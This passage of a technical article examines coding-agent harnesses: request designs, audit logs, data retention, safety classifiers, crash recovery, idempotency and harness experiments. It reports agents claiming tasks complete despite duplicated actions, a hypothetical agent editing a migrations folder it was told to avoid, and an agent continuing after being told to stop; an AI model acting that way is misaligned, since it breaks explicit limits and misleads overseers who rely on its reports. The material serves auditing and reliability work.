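If a coding agent loses its connection, the harness can resend the conversation history, provided it has kept it, so that the agent can continue the task. InfoQ suggests restarting the task from scratch, which is poor advice for a coding agent because its edits and commands have already changed the project. A restarted agent would find, for example, a half-changed date parser and have no record of why it had been changed.

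### Whether stateless requests help an auditor

OpenAI doesn't list auditing among its reasons for the January design, but it plausibly helped with auditing. Because the client has to send every item, it must also hold every item and can log them all. Each request is also a complete record of what the client supplied.

The date-parsing task shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent edits a migration at step 61, and an auditor wants to know whether the developer's ban was still in the prompt. If the conversation began with five items and each step added three, the two kinds of request would look like this:

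```
full resend          input                  185 items, from the

developer's message

to the result of step 60

connection memory    previous_response_id   resp_60
                     input                  the result of step 60
```

A saved copy of a request that resends the full conversation is enough to show an auditor what the model received at step 60. If the request instead refers to earlier turns by the previous response's identifier, the auditor has to follow the identifiers back to step 1, and a single missing entry can break the chain. A full resend is better evidence in this respect, but a harness can make up most of the difference by logging the conversation items with their identifiers. It needs those items for reconnecting anyway, so the only extra work is writing them to the log.

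A harness like Ark loses its memory in a crash, including any conversation items it hasn't saved. Server-side compaction can also leave gaps in the record. OpenAI can compact the history during an ordinary call, after which the client keeps sending only new items. A harness that logged what it sent but ignored what came back would have no record of the change.

Even a complete log may contain reasoning that an auditor can't read. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items by default and tells developers who manage their own history to send back every output item. The server decrypts the reasoning so the model can continue from it. For ZDR customers, Bolin explains, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so reading the reasoning later would take both the client's copy and OpenAI's key. He describes decryption only as part of running the model, so an auditor can't assume OpenAI would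 decrypt the reasoning on request. The log can still show which reasoning items were in the prompt and in what order.

The client's copy also lacks the system message that OpenAI adds to the prompt. OpenAI warns that changing the request's reasoning setting can rewrite instructions in that message, so two requests with identical items could produce different prompts. Recording the model, date and settings lets an auditor spot that possibility, but only OpenAI has the message's exact wording.

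Stateless requests probably make good logging easier, but they don't guarantee it. They give an auditor the customer's side of the exchange in a convenient form but don't reveal the provider's side.

### Zero data retention and the only copy

OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the customer's content from those logs and forces the "store" option to false. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use it. Even with ZDR, OpenAI may hold encrypted cache values for up to 24 hours, and data sent to outside tools connected through MCP is subject to those tools' retention rules. Anthropic's version also has exceptions, and the company still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated checks for misuse.

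Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover hosted sessions at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI excludes its Agents API even when the customer supplies the sandbox. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of its Managed Agents until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents and stores the transcripts itself.

ZDR protects confidential code, but it can leave the client's log as the only full copy of the conversation. If a developer then deletes an awkward entry, an auditor has no provider copy to compare with the log. With stored responses, the auditor could retrieve the response from step 61 and check that the log matches it. The provider keeps responses for only 30 days by default, however, so this check would no longer be possible if a migration error surfaced six weeks later. A customer that uses ZDR should copy its logs, as the agent writes them, to storage that neither the agent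 nor the developer can alter.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six recent models with stricter retention rules, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The company keeps prompts and responses for these models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary exemption while it introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

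OpenAI has developed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of risk. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), the content stays on infrastructure they control.

Either system could give an auditor a second record, separate from the harness's log. This record would not be independent of the customer, but the customer could keep it out of reach of the team running the agent. Both companies designed these records to detect misuse, so a customer who wants to use them to reconstruct a session should first check that they contain enough information.

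### Safety checks that process only new input

OpenAI made WebSocket mode faster partly by having some safety classifiers process only new input. When the API handled every request independently, it processed the full history each time. Yu and Nathan don't name the classifiers that changed, report detection rates before and after, or explain whether a classifier carries its earlier findings forward.

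The effect depends on those details. If each harmful message is recognisable on its own, checking it once when it arrives should be enough. If the harm lies in a combination of messages, a classifier that checks only the newest one could miss it. The server still has the earlier messages in memory, so other checks may well use them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. The order to stop and the later action could arrive in different requests. OpenAI adds that its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems evaluate each interaction individually and that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. But OpenAI doesn't define an interaction as a single request, so this isn't evidence that WebSocket mode has weakened detection.

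A provider's classifiers also look mainly for violations of the provider's own policies, and an edit to a migrations folder wouldn't normally be one.

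## The session log, crash recovery and replay

A harness that holds the whole conversation can resend it after a lost connection. If the harness itself crashes, anything it kept only in memory is gone, so it also has to save the session as it works. Many programs do this by overwriting one file with their current state. That is enough for a restart, but the file contains no trace of how the program got there. Event sourcing saves the changes instead. The program appends each event to a log, never edits an earlier one, and computes its current state from the list:

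state = fold(events)

A fold starts with an empty state and works through the list, updating the state with one event at a time:

state after event n = apply(state after event n − 1, event n)

An auditor can recover an agent's state at step 40 by applying the logged events in order up to that step. This is a fold, like calculating a bank balance from a list of deposits and withdrawals. Anyone with the same list and rule gets the same balance, and stopping partway through the list gives the balance on an earlier date. Unlike Dex's formula for an agent, this fold includes no model call.

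### A crash after six events

Suppose the developer also asks the agent to comment on the bug's page in the issue tracker once the date test passes. The harness logs each call before running it, and crashes after the sixth event:

```
1  message  fix the failing date test; leave the migrations
            folder alone; comment on issue 214 when done
2  call     call_1   print the parsing function
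3  result   call_1   the function's code
4  call     call_2   change the date format and run the test
5  result   call_2   the test passes
6  call     call_3   comment on issue 214: "Date test fixed"
   (crash)
```

Let the state consist of the conversation and the open calls, meaning calls that have no result yet. The fold then runs as follows:

| After event | Items in the conversation | Open calls |
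|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 2 | call_1 |
| 3 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 4 | call_2 |
| 5 | 5 | none |
| 6 | 6 | call_3 |

A new harness that reads this log has the ban on migrations, the code and the passing test, so it doesn't need to fix the parser again. But it can't determine whether the comment exists, because the log would be the same whether the crash came before the request left the machine, while the request was on its way, or after the tracker posted the comment.

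If the harness had logged calls only together with their results, the log would end at event 5, and the new harness would have no record of the attempt to comment. It would call the model, which would request the comment again, and the issue might end up with two. Because the call was logged first, the new harness knows to check whether the comment was posted.

### OpenHands V1: one conversation state

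The first version of OpenHands, V0, ran the agent and its sandbox as separate processes, and either could crash while the other kept running. It also had more than 140 configuration fields, which different parts of the program changed in place, so two runs with the same settings could still diverge.

In the redesigned version, V1, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues made the agent, its tools and its model settings immutable. The harness validates each of them on creation. Everything that changes belongs to one conversation state, which consists of an append-only event log and a small set of fields, such as the agent's status and the rule for when a user must confirm an action. The harness stores each event in a separate file and overwrites the fields in a single file. To resume after a crash, the harness loads that single file, replays the events and scans for actions without a matching result.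 In the example, the scan would find call_3.

V1's state therefore cannot always be rebuilt from events alone. The overwritten file contains only the latest confirmation rule. V1 has an event type for changes to state fields, but it also allows changes without logging them. A developer who may later need to know which rule applied at step 61 should check that changes to the rule are logged.

V1's harness stores each compaction as an event that lists the forgotten events and contains the summary that replaces them. Before a model call, the harness substitutes the summary for those events in the model's input but keeps the originals in the log. An auditor can use the log to reconstruct both the full history at any step and the shortened version the model received.

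V0 and V1 served users side by side for 15 days. Excluding errors from model providers, V0 had 78.0 system errors per 1,000 conversations and V1 had 30.0. Infrastructure caused 69.8 of V0's errors per 1,000 conversations and none of V1's. Of those 69.8, 43.0 were failed authentication between the machines that managed conversations and the machines that ran tools, and 18.8 came from calling a sandbox before it was ready. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues credit V1's lack of infrastructure errors to running the agent and its tools together, which removed the network link between them. The fall in errors therefore does not measure the effect of event sourcing. Most of V1's errors came from a compaction bug that has since been fixed.

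To measure the log's overhead, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues replayed 39,870 events from 433 coding conversations through V1's storage code. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. For the longest conversation, with 358 events, rebuilding the state took 18.9 milliseconds and full crash recovery took 32.1 milliseconds. These delays are negligible because a model call usually takes between one and 30 seconds. The conversations are short by current standards, but if recovery time grows in proportion to the log, recovering 10,000 events would still take less than a second.

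### Managed Agents: the log outside the container

In April 2026 Anthropic described a redesign of Managed Agents that went the opposite way and separated the harness from the tools. The first design lost the session when the shared container died, and it also made failures hard to diagnose. Engineers had only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often held user data.

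In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and the session log is outside both. A few calls connect them:

- `emitEvent(id, event)` appends an event to the session log while the agent works.
- `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness after the old one fails.
- `getSession(id)` gives the new harness the event log, and it resumes from the last event.
- `execute(name, input)` runs a tool, including anything in the container, and returns text.
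- `provision({resources})` sets up a new container from a standard recipe.

If a container fails, the harness reports this to the model as a tool-call error, and the model can retry in a new container.

Anthropic found that the median wait for a session's first token of output fell by about 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. The waits fell because sessions no longer had to wait for a container, which the harness now creates only when the model needs one. Anthropic gave no figures for lost sessions or failed recoveries before and after the change, so the only support for a reliability benefit is the design argument, which is strong.

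The two teams moved the harness in opposite directions because they had different failures to fix. OpenHands had trouble with the link between agent and tools, while Anthropic kept losing everything at once. Both designs use a durable, append-only log and a harness that any new copy can replace. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* describes a layer that adds this durability to existing harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, by logging completed model and tool calls so that a new process can continue an interrupted turn.

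However, a log of the conversation doesn't restore the agent's files. If the container dies after event 5 and the recipe makes a fresh copy of the repository, the log contains a passing test but the new container has the old date parser. The harness needs to save the files too, or at least tell the model that they may have reverted to an earlier version.

### Proposals that put the log first

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) builds the agent around its log. The model has no permission to write files. It returns a structured proposal, and an ordinary program called the orchestrator checks the proposal against a schema and a set of allowed paths, applies it and logs it. The orchestrator also computes a task list from the log. A verification command later recomputes the list and compares its hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the stored one.

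Dos Santos Filho tried this on two projects, a landing page and a clinical dashboard. The landing page had nine tasks and produced 49 events. Four models worked on the dashboard for about 15 hours, producing 86 events, and had finished 31 of its 50 tasks at the time of analysis. The orchestrator rejected no proposals in either project, so the runs show that models can keep to the format but don't test what happens when they break it. Neither project included a crash test or a comparison with another harness.

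The second project also weakened its log by dropping the events for file writes, which it said a reader could infer from the events for claiming and completing tasks. A reader can't infer a file's contents from those events. The hash covers the task list but not the code, so a successful check shows only that the list matches the log. The published counts don't fully match, with 30 completion events for 31 finished tasks.

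*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system in which the goal, rules, model calls and results are all events. Small pieces of code called behaviours react to changes in the state and append new events. Each event identifies the one that caused it, so a reader can trace a statement in a final report back to the model call that produced it. Nakajima demonstrated this with one investment-research example that produced 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave identical logs because the demonstration used recorded responses throughout. This shows that replay works, but Nakajima does not claim that the design helps an agent do its tasks.

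Amazon's L3M has the most careful order of operations. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, give one process, the sequencer, the sole right to append to an agent's log. Everything else, including a model's reply or a finished tool, only sends it a signal. The sequencer then does the following:

1. It records the new signals that are consistent with the log.
2. It computes from the log what should happen next, such as a model call or a tool call.
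3. It stores a record of each of those actions.
4. Only then does it start them.

*LogAct* (2026) similarly requires an agent's intention and enough votes in favour to be in a shared log before the agent acts on it.

If L3M's process is killed, the next one closes whatever was open, just as it would after a user's interruption. Eisenach and colleagues proved this equivalence in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the proof covers a model of the loop and not every service it calls. They say the procedure recovers the conversation but does not guarantee that each outside action happens exactly once. They ran L3M on 37 command-line tasks to measure the effect of restricting its tools and reviewing its actions, but did not test recovery. With a shell and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 59.5% for Claude Code with the same model. L3M's prompts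 and context management were untuned, so the gap is weak evidence about its log.

### Rebuilding, rerunning and undoing

"Replay" can mean rebuilding a session's state from recorded outputs or running the model again. People sometimes also expect replay to undo the agent's actions.

Rebuilding the state uses the recorded model replies and tool results and makes no new calls. It gives the same state every time, as long as the code doing the fold hasn't changed and depends on nothing outside the log. To test this, ActiveGraph has a strict mode that reruns the behaviours with the recorded responses, compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. A behaviour that reads the computer's clock, for example, would fail.

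Time can affect the state in less obvious ways. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes an agent with ten append-only stores, in which confidence in a remembered fact halves every 30 days by default:

confidence after t days = original confidence × 2^(−t/30)

An auditor who rebuilds the state today must set the clock back to the moment of the agent's decision, or the values will be lower than those the agent had. Springdrift also loads only the last 30 days of entries into its working memory when it starts. Brady ran one copy, with one operator, for 23 days, so this limit was probably never reached. He reconstructed one 56-second cycle, with six model calls and five tool calls, from the logs alone. This shows that the records can be sufficient, though he chose the example himself.

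An auditor can test what caused an agent's action by running the model again from an earlier point in the log. Suppose the agent edited a migration at step 61, after a summary had dropped the ban on changing the migrations folder. The auditor could copy the log up to step 60, restore the ban and let the model continue. If the model leaves the folder alone in 19 of 20 attempts, the missing ban was probably the cause. A single attempt would show very little, since the model's choices vary.

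ActiveGraph calls such a copy a fork and reuses recorded responses up to the point of the change, so if someone changes step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from there on have to run again. ActiveGraph looks up a recorded tool result by the tool's name and arguments. That isn't enough for a coding agent, because the same test command has the same arguments before and after an edit but should give a different result. The lookup would also have to use the call's position in the log.

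Undoing an agent's changes requires saved copies of whatever it changed. Before an L3M file tool writes to a file, the harness stores the old contents in Git. Rewinding to an earlier turn restores the files and branches, and adds a record of the rewind to the log without deleting the later events. Rewinding can't undo a request already sent to a website or code already pushed to another server. If the agent had run a migration against a live database, restoring the migration file would not reverse the changes to the database.

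Rewinding can even make the agent repeat an action. If the developer rewinds the date-parsing session to event 5, the comment disappears from the model's context but stays on the issue. The model is then likely to post it again, unless the harness adds a note that the comment is already there.

### Why restarts repeat work

Frameworks differ in how they treat finished work when a run resumes. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them with scripted workflows and counted how often each action ran. CrewAI 1.15.2 reran completed work, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph 1.2.9 avoided repeats when a workflow paused for a person, but after a forced kill it reran work it had already recorded as done. LlamaIndex Workflows warns users that earlier work may run again and tells them to make it safe to repeat. No two frameworks behaved alike, so a developer who moves an agent between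 them can't assume that a restart will have the same effects.

When new harnesses are easy to start, two can be started for the same session. Khan had several processes resume the same paused workflow at once after a single approval. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. A database migration approved once could therefore run several times. Requiring each process to claim the approval in shared storage before acting fixed the problem, because only one claim could succeed.

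Agents can also repeat work without a crash. If a script makes four changes to outside services and fails on the third, the first two have already taken effect. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs of agents that write code to operate simulated apps, including shopping and mail. They found 143 cases where a failed script had clearly changed something and they could judge what followed. The agent's recovery did lasting harm in 30 of these, and they estimate a rate of about 25% across the whole collection. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Almost all the cases come from the shopping app, and over half come from one small model, so the rate for current coding agents could be quite different.

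### Checking before a retry

An agent can avoid repeating an action by first checking whether it happened, but this is unreliable while the request is still in transit. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models and services such as billing, ticketing and deployment. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when it had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, because they checked first, and in 56% when the request was still in transit.

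Li proves that better checking can't rule out duplicate requests. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that can finish the task after a lost request must at some point send it again. If a request is delayed beyond that point, the agent resends it too, and both copies take effect. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

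A harness crash leaves the same uncertainty as a lost reply. The new harness may find no comment on issue 214 because the tracker is still processing the first request.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an issue's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment isn't. An idempotency key can make a non-idempotent operation safe to repeat. The client attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the service carries out the request at most once for that identifier. If the identifier arrives again, the service returns the original result.

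When Li added an optional key to every operation, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. The agents' own reports were little help in finding duplicates, because agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes that had one.

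For this reason, the harness should choose the key. Trofimov and Novikov let a small model supply its own identifiers in 17 episodes, and it kept giving new ones to operations it had already done. Dos Santos Filho's schema has the same weakness, because it requires a key but lets the agent supply it. Computing the key from the contents of the call doesn't fully work either, partly because an agent may have good reason to make the same call twice, such as adding the same product to a cart. Trofimov and Novikov found that this method would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 episodes it would also have matched actions the task required.

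The session log is a better source for the key. Event 6 has an identifier, call_3, which the harness recorded before sending the request. The harness can combine this identifier with the session's to make the key. After the crash, the new harness reads event 6 and sends the same request with the same key. This works only if the harness repeats the recorded call itself. If it prompts the model for the next step instead, the model's new request will be call_4, with a new key, and the tracker will add a second comment.

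A key prevents a duplicate action but doesn't establish whether the action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a harness at chosen points, including just after an action took effect and before the harness recorded it. Simpler versions of the harness repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials of crashes and repeated requests. The full version, which had a log, keys and a check of the outside service after each crash, repeated none. With only the check turned off, there were still no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed an action, the harness couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The agent's work may still be fine, but the record has a gap for an auditor.

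The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. This probably matters little for a coding agent, because model calls take up most of its time. The more serious drawback is that Xu's harness does not mark an action as complete until it has saved the evidence, so when Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved even though nothing else had gone wrong. A developer has to decide in advance whether a full disk should stop the agent or only leave a gap in its log.

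### Recovering the date-parsing session

Most of a coding agent's actions are easier to recover than a comment on someone else's server. The right response to an open call depends on the kind of call:

| Open call | What the new harness can do |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Run it again |
| An edit through the editing tool | Look for the old and new text in the file |
| A shell command | Compare the project's files with the last recorded version, and check any outside service it used |
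| A remote request with a key | Send it again with the same key |
| A remote request without a key | Check the service, and ask the developer if the request could still be in transit |

Repeating an edit is fairly safe, because the editing tool returns an error if the old text is no longer there. Xu saw the same effect with an operation that changed a case's status only if the case was still in its earlier state. Even the simplest harness never applied that operation twice.

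Asking a person whether an action took effect can be safer than having the agent check. Li found that when a service offered no way to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of episodes in which the action had taken effect. They duplicated 13% of those actions, compared with 28% to 31% of actions they could check, because a check could give a false sense of certainty.

Whatever the new harness does, it should append its findings as well as act on them. If the tracker doesn't accept keys and the new harness finds the comment, the log could continue like this:

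```
7  recovery  new harness started; call_3 has no result
8  check     issue 214 has the comment "Date test fixed"
9  result    call_3   posted; confirmed by event 8,
                      original reply lost
```

If the harness wrote only "call_3 failed" at event 7, the model might post the comment again, and an auditor would have a log that contradicts the issue tracker.

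## Experiments that change the runtime and keep the model fixed

Logs, keys and recovery checks limit the damage from a crash. Researchers test whether a harness also helps an agent finish ordinary tasks by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only the harness.

Fan and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments. They kept one execution loop and varied how the harness managed context, which tools it offered and whether it maintained a plan. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30B, 120B and 550B parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128B). The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified (500 real bug reports from Python projects) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks).

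The study tested each model on each benchmark in 22 settings. Twenty of these combined five ways of managing context with four window sizes, one removed the plan, and one replaced the tools with a shell. With four models and two benchmarks, the total is 176 settings. Each task ran once per setting.

### Context management and window size

The five methods were no management, stubs, stubs with a recall tool, summaries, and stubs followed by summaries. The table gives the average gain in success rate from the other four methods over no management, in percentage points.

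| Context window | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The gain shrank because fewer unmanaged runs overflowed in a larger window. On Terminal-Bench, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 61% to 12%, and the drop on SWE-Bench Verified was steeper. No managed run overflowed at any window size. In the smallest window without management, Nemotron-3 550B solved only 6.4% of the bug reports, fewer than the 30B model. With management, it solved between 51% and 58%. Fan and colleagues also had a language model label each step, and found that management made runs longer but hardly changed the mix of searching, editing and testing.

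The choice of method had much less effect on success. Adding the recall tool to stubs raised the success rate in 15 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in three. Most models did not use the tool. In one setting, Nemotron-3 30B used it about four times per task, and its success rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than with plain stubs.

Lewis found the same pattern with the harness Yuj and a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.6. In the control setting, Yuj sent the model the full conversation and stopped when the conversation filled the context window. In the treatment setting, Yuj shortened tool results according to their age, reminded the agent to change approach when it repeated itself, and corrected a few predictable command problems. Both settings allowed 480 seconds for each of 169 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified.

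| Context window | Solved, control | Solved, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the treatment solved 34 tasks that the control missed and failed five that the control solved. Widening the window helped even more. The control solved 59 more tasks with 262,144 tokens than with 20,480. Three other models also solved more tasks with the treatment in the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 to 53.

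The gap also closed in a wide window on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. The treatment solved 72 of 316 tasks in a tight window, compared with 31 for the control, but in a wide window it solved 99 and the control 101. FeatureBench, which has 183 tasks, was a partial exception. Both settings solved five tasks in a wide window, but the treatment's patches passed an average of 30.7% of the tests they were meant to fix, compared with 23.9% for the control.

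Lewis tested the treatment as a package, so the gain can't be attributed to any single rule. In the widest window, the treatment solved no more SWE-Bench tasks than the control even though the reminders were still active, which suggests that the extra room mattered most. The gain also required more computation. In the smallest window, the treatment made about twice as many model calls as the control, mainly because its runs continued after the control's had stopped.

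### Predefined tools or a shell alone

Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools, including a shell, with a shell alone. Both settings used the largest window, stubs followed by summaries, and a plan.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified, all tools | SWE-Bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
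| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The predefined tools raised the 30B model's score on the bug reports by 15.0 points. The 550B model scored 3.6 points higher with only a shell, at 53% lower cost. With only the shell, it did more with each command. Its largest edit in a task had a median of 54 lines instead of 18, and it returned to files it had already edited about a third as often.

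Mistral's result reversed between the benchmarks. When it had every tool, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but 40% on the bug reports. With only the shell, it ended about a third of its bug-report runs without editing a file, compared with 1.2% with every tool. Developers therefore can't choose tools based on a model's size or general ability, and have to test the model on the kind of work it will do. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, too few for any difference there except the 30B model's to be statistically significant.

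Removing the editing tool also removed the rule that the agent must read a file before editing it, the harness's tracking of file contents and the automatic check for Python errors. The model's instructions changed too. The experiment therefore compared two whole interfaces and did not isolate the effect of typed arguments.

For the 550B model, the setting with the higher success rate and lower cost also left a poorer record, because the agent made every edit through the shell. Fan and colleagues didn't test a shell combined with file comparisons, but comparing files needs no extra model calls, so this combination would probably keep most of the saving.

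### Planning

In the planning setting, the harness instructed the model to write a plan before acting, let it update the plan through a tool, and included the current version in every prompt. Without planning, Nemotron-3 30B usually stopped early. Its median run on the bug reports lasted five steps, and 69% of its runs ended without an edit. With planning, the median rose to 40 steps and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%.

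The 550B model and Mistral didn't need a plan to keep going. Planning cut their costs on the bug reports by about 30%, while their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the steps that planning saved were checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant because leaving them out barely affected the results.

They may not be redundant for a reviewer. In the date-parsing task, a full test run after the edit could be the only recorded evidence that the agent broke nothing else. A developer who needs that evidence should have the harness run the tests at the end, whatever the plan contains.

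The harness adds the plan to each prompt without storing that copy in the conversation history. An auditor can still recover the plan from the dated log, because every update is a tool call with the new plan as its argument. The auditor can then compare what the agent said it would do with what it did.

### Project records and independent checks

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a project record to Claude Code, kept outside the conversation, and tests it with Claude Sonnet 5. The agent records its current hypothesis, findings and decisions, the links between files, and the methods that keep failing. Fixed rules turn this record into a short brief for the agent. Before some changes, such as altering how other code calls a function, the harness searches for callers, tests and documents that the change might affect. If the agent seems stuck, a separate model session reads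 the whole record and suggests what to do next.

Zou and colleagues first tried this on chains of refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. Claude Code completed 29.4% of the chains alone and 35.3% with the added records. These percentages would fit five and six chains out of 17, so the difference may be a single chain. The result for follow-up work is more convincing. The share of checks passed on related imports, function calls and documentation rose from 87.0% to 95.4%, while the share passed on the requested changes rose by only 1.3 points. One would expect this from a harness that searches for affected files, although the checks on function calls didn't improve.

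*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the account of progress from the agent that does the work. A manager, which has no access to the files, sets one subtask at a time, and an executor carries it out in a fresh context. A model called the auditor then inspects the result with read-only tools. The manager marks an item as complete only if the inspection supports it.

The harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks combining desktop applications and the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Claude Code did the underlying work both with and without the harness. The harness also raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on 34 desktop tasks from 20.6% to 35.3%, but in that comparison the two settings also differed in how the agent could act on the computer.

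The harness's effect on token use depended on the model. On 17 game-related tasks, it cut Opus's average use from 16.5 to 11.1 million tokens but raised Qwen's from 10.7 to 34.3 million. Both models scored higher with the harness. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model meets a subtask's requirements in fewer attempts, while a weaker one uses tokens on repeated correction.

Zou and colleagues compared both harnesses with plain Claude Code on 37 chains of related bugs. A regression here is a test that passed before the agent's work and failed afterwards.

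| Harness | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Leftover inconsistencies | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 60 | 300 seconds |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 43 | 383 seconds |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 69 | 2,214 seconds |

Claude Code fixed more bugs with StateHarness than without it but also caused more regressions, so better project notes don't reliably protect working code. The counts are small, and one careless edit can add many regressions. In one task, Claude Code alone changed some shared parsing code, ran only the tests for the bug it was fixing and broke ten other tests. With StateHarness, it made a similar change, reran related tests, found a failure and narrowed the fix. In another task, the agent with StateHarness recorded that its result had missed the target but stopped anyway.

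LongHorizon-Harness did worse than plain Claude Code on these chains, despite taking seven times as long. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing harness, who may not have used LongHorizon-Harness as effectively as possible. In their tests on five long terminal tasks, it beat Claude Code with an average score of 0.53 to 0.43, while StateHarness scored 0.58. Independent inspection may help less with bug fixing than with desktop work, because failing tests already expose many mistakes.

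Each design leaves useful but incomplete evidence. StateHarness keeps the agent's reasons for its decisions, but these are the agent's own claims. LongHorizon-Harness links each completed item to an inspection by a separate model, which is stronger evidence, but it discards the executor's history after every round. An investigator could learn that the date test passed and still be unable to find the command that changed a migration. The harness could save the history in the session log without changing the rest of the design.

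### Harness updates with an unchanged model

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the harness contributes when an agent gets worse after an update, a decline users often blame on the model. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source harness, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. They ran each task twice per release, for 3,500 runs in all.

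The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. The best score came from one of the earliest releases. Some of the variation is chance, and the repeated runs make it possible to estimate how much. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs of it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The runs disagreed 12.3% of the time, so p(1 − p) averages about 0.0615. Each release's score is an average over 100 runs, which gives:

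standard deviation = √(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

A range of 16 points is too wide to be all chance, but a change of a few points between two releases is weak evidence that the update had any effect. The score rose seven points from version 0.5.0 to 0.5.1, which Ben Sghaier and colleagues tentatively link to a five-line change in the model's sampling settings. That rise is only about two standard deviations for a difference between two scores, and among 34 updates, one or two changes of that size would be likely even if no update had any effect.

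The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used an average of 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used nearly 668,000. The opening prompt had grown by about 8% and the number of model calls by 18%, and the harness sent the longer prompt again with every call. One update, released a day after the previous version, left the success rate at 26% and raised token use by 52%. It rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presented tool output to the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which checked that the code worked but not how the agent behaved with it.

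This evidence comes from one harness with one mid-sized model, and the harness's developers may have designed later releases for newer models. But other harnesses change at a similar pace. Over the period studied, Codex averaged 12 releases a week and OpenCode 18, and many harnesses update automatically by default. An agent that waits over a weekend for approval could resume with different tools or a different summary prompt. The session log should therefore record the harness version at the start and at every restart.

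### Comparisons between whole harnesses

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 feature requests for a large iPhone app. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of the tasks with OpenCode and 12% with Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent. The result is widely quoted as an example of the harness's importance, and Gertler and colleagues cite it as a sixfold difference.

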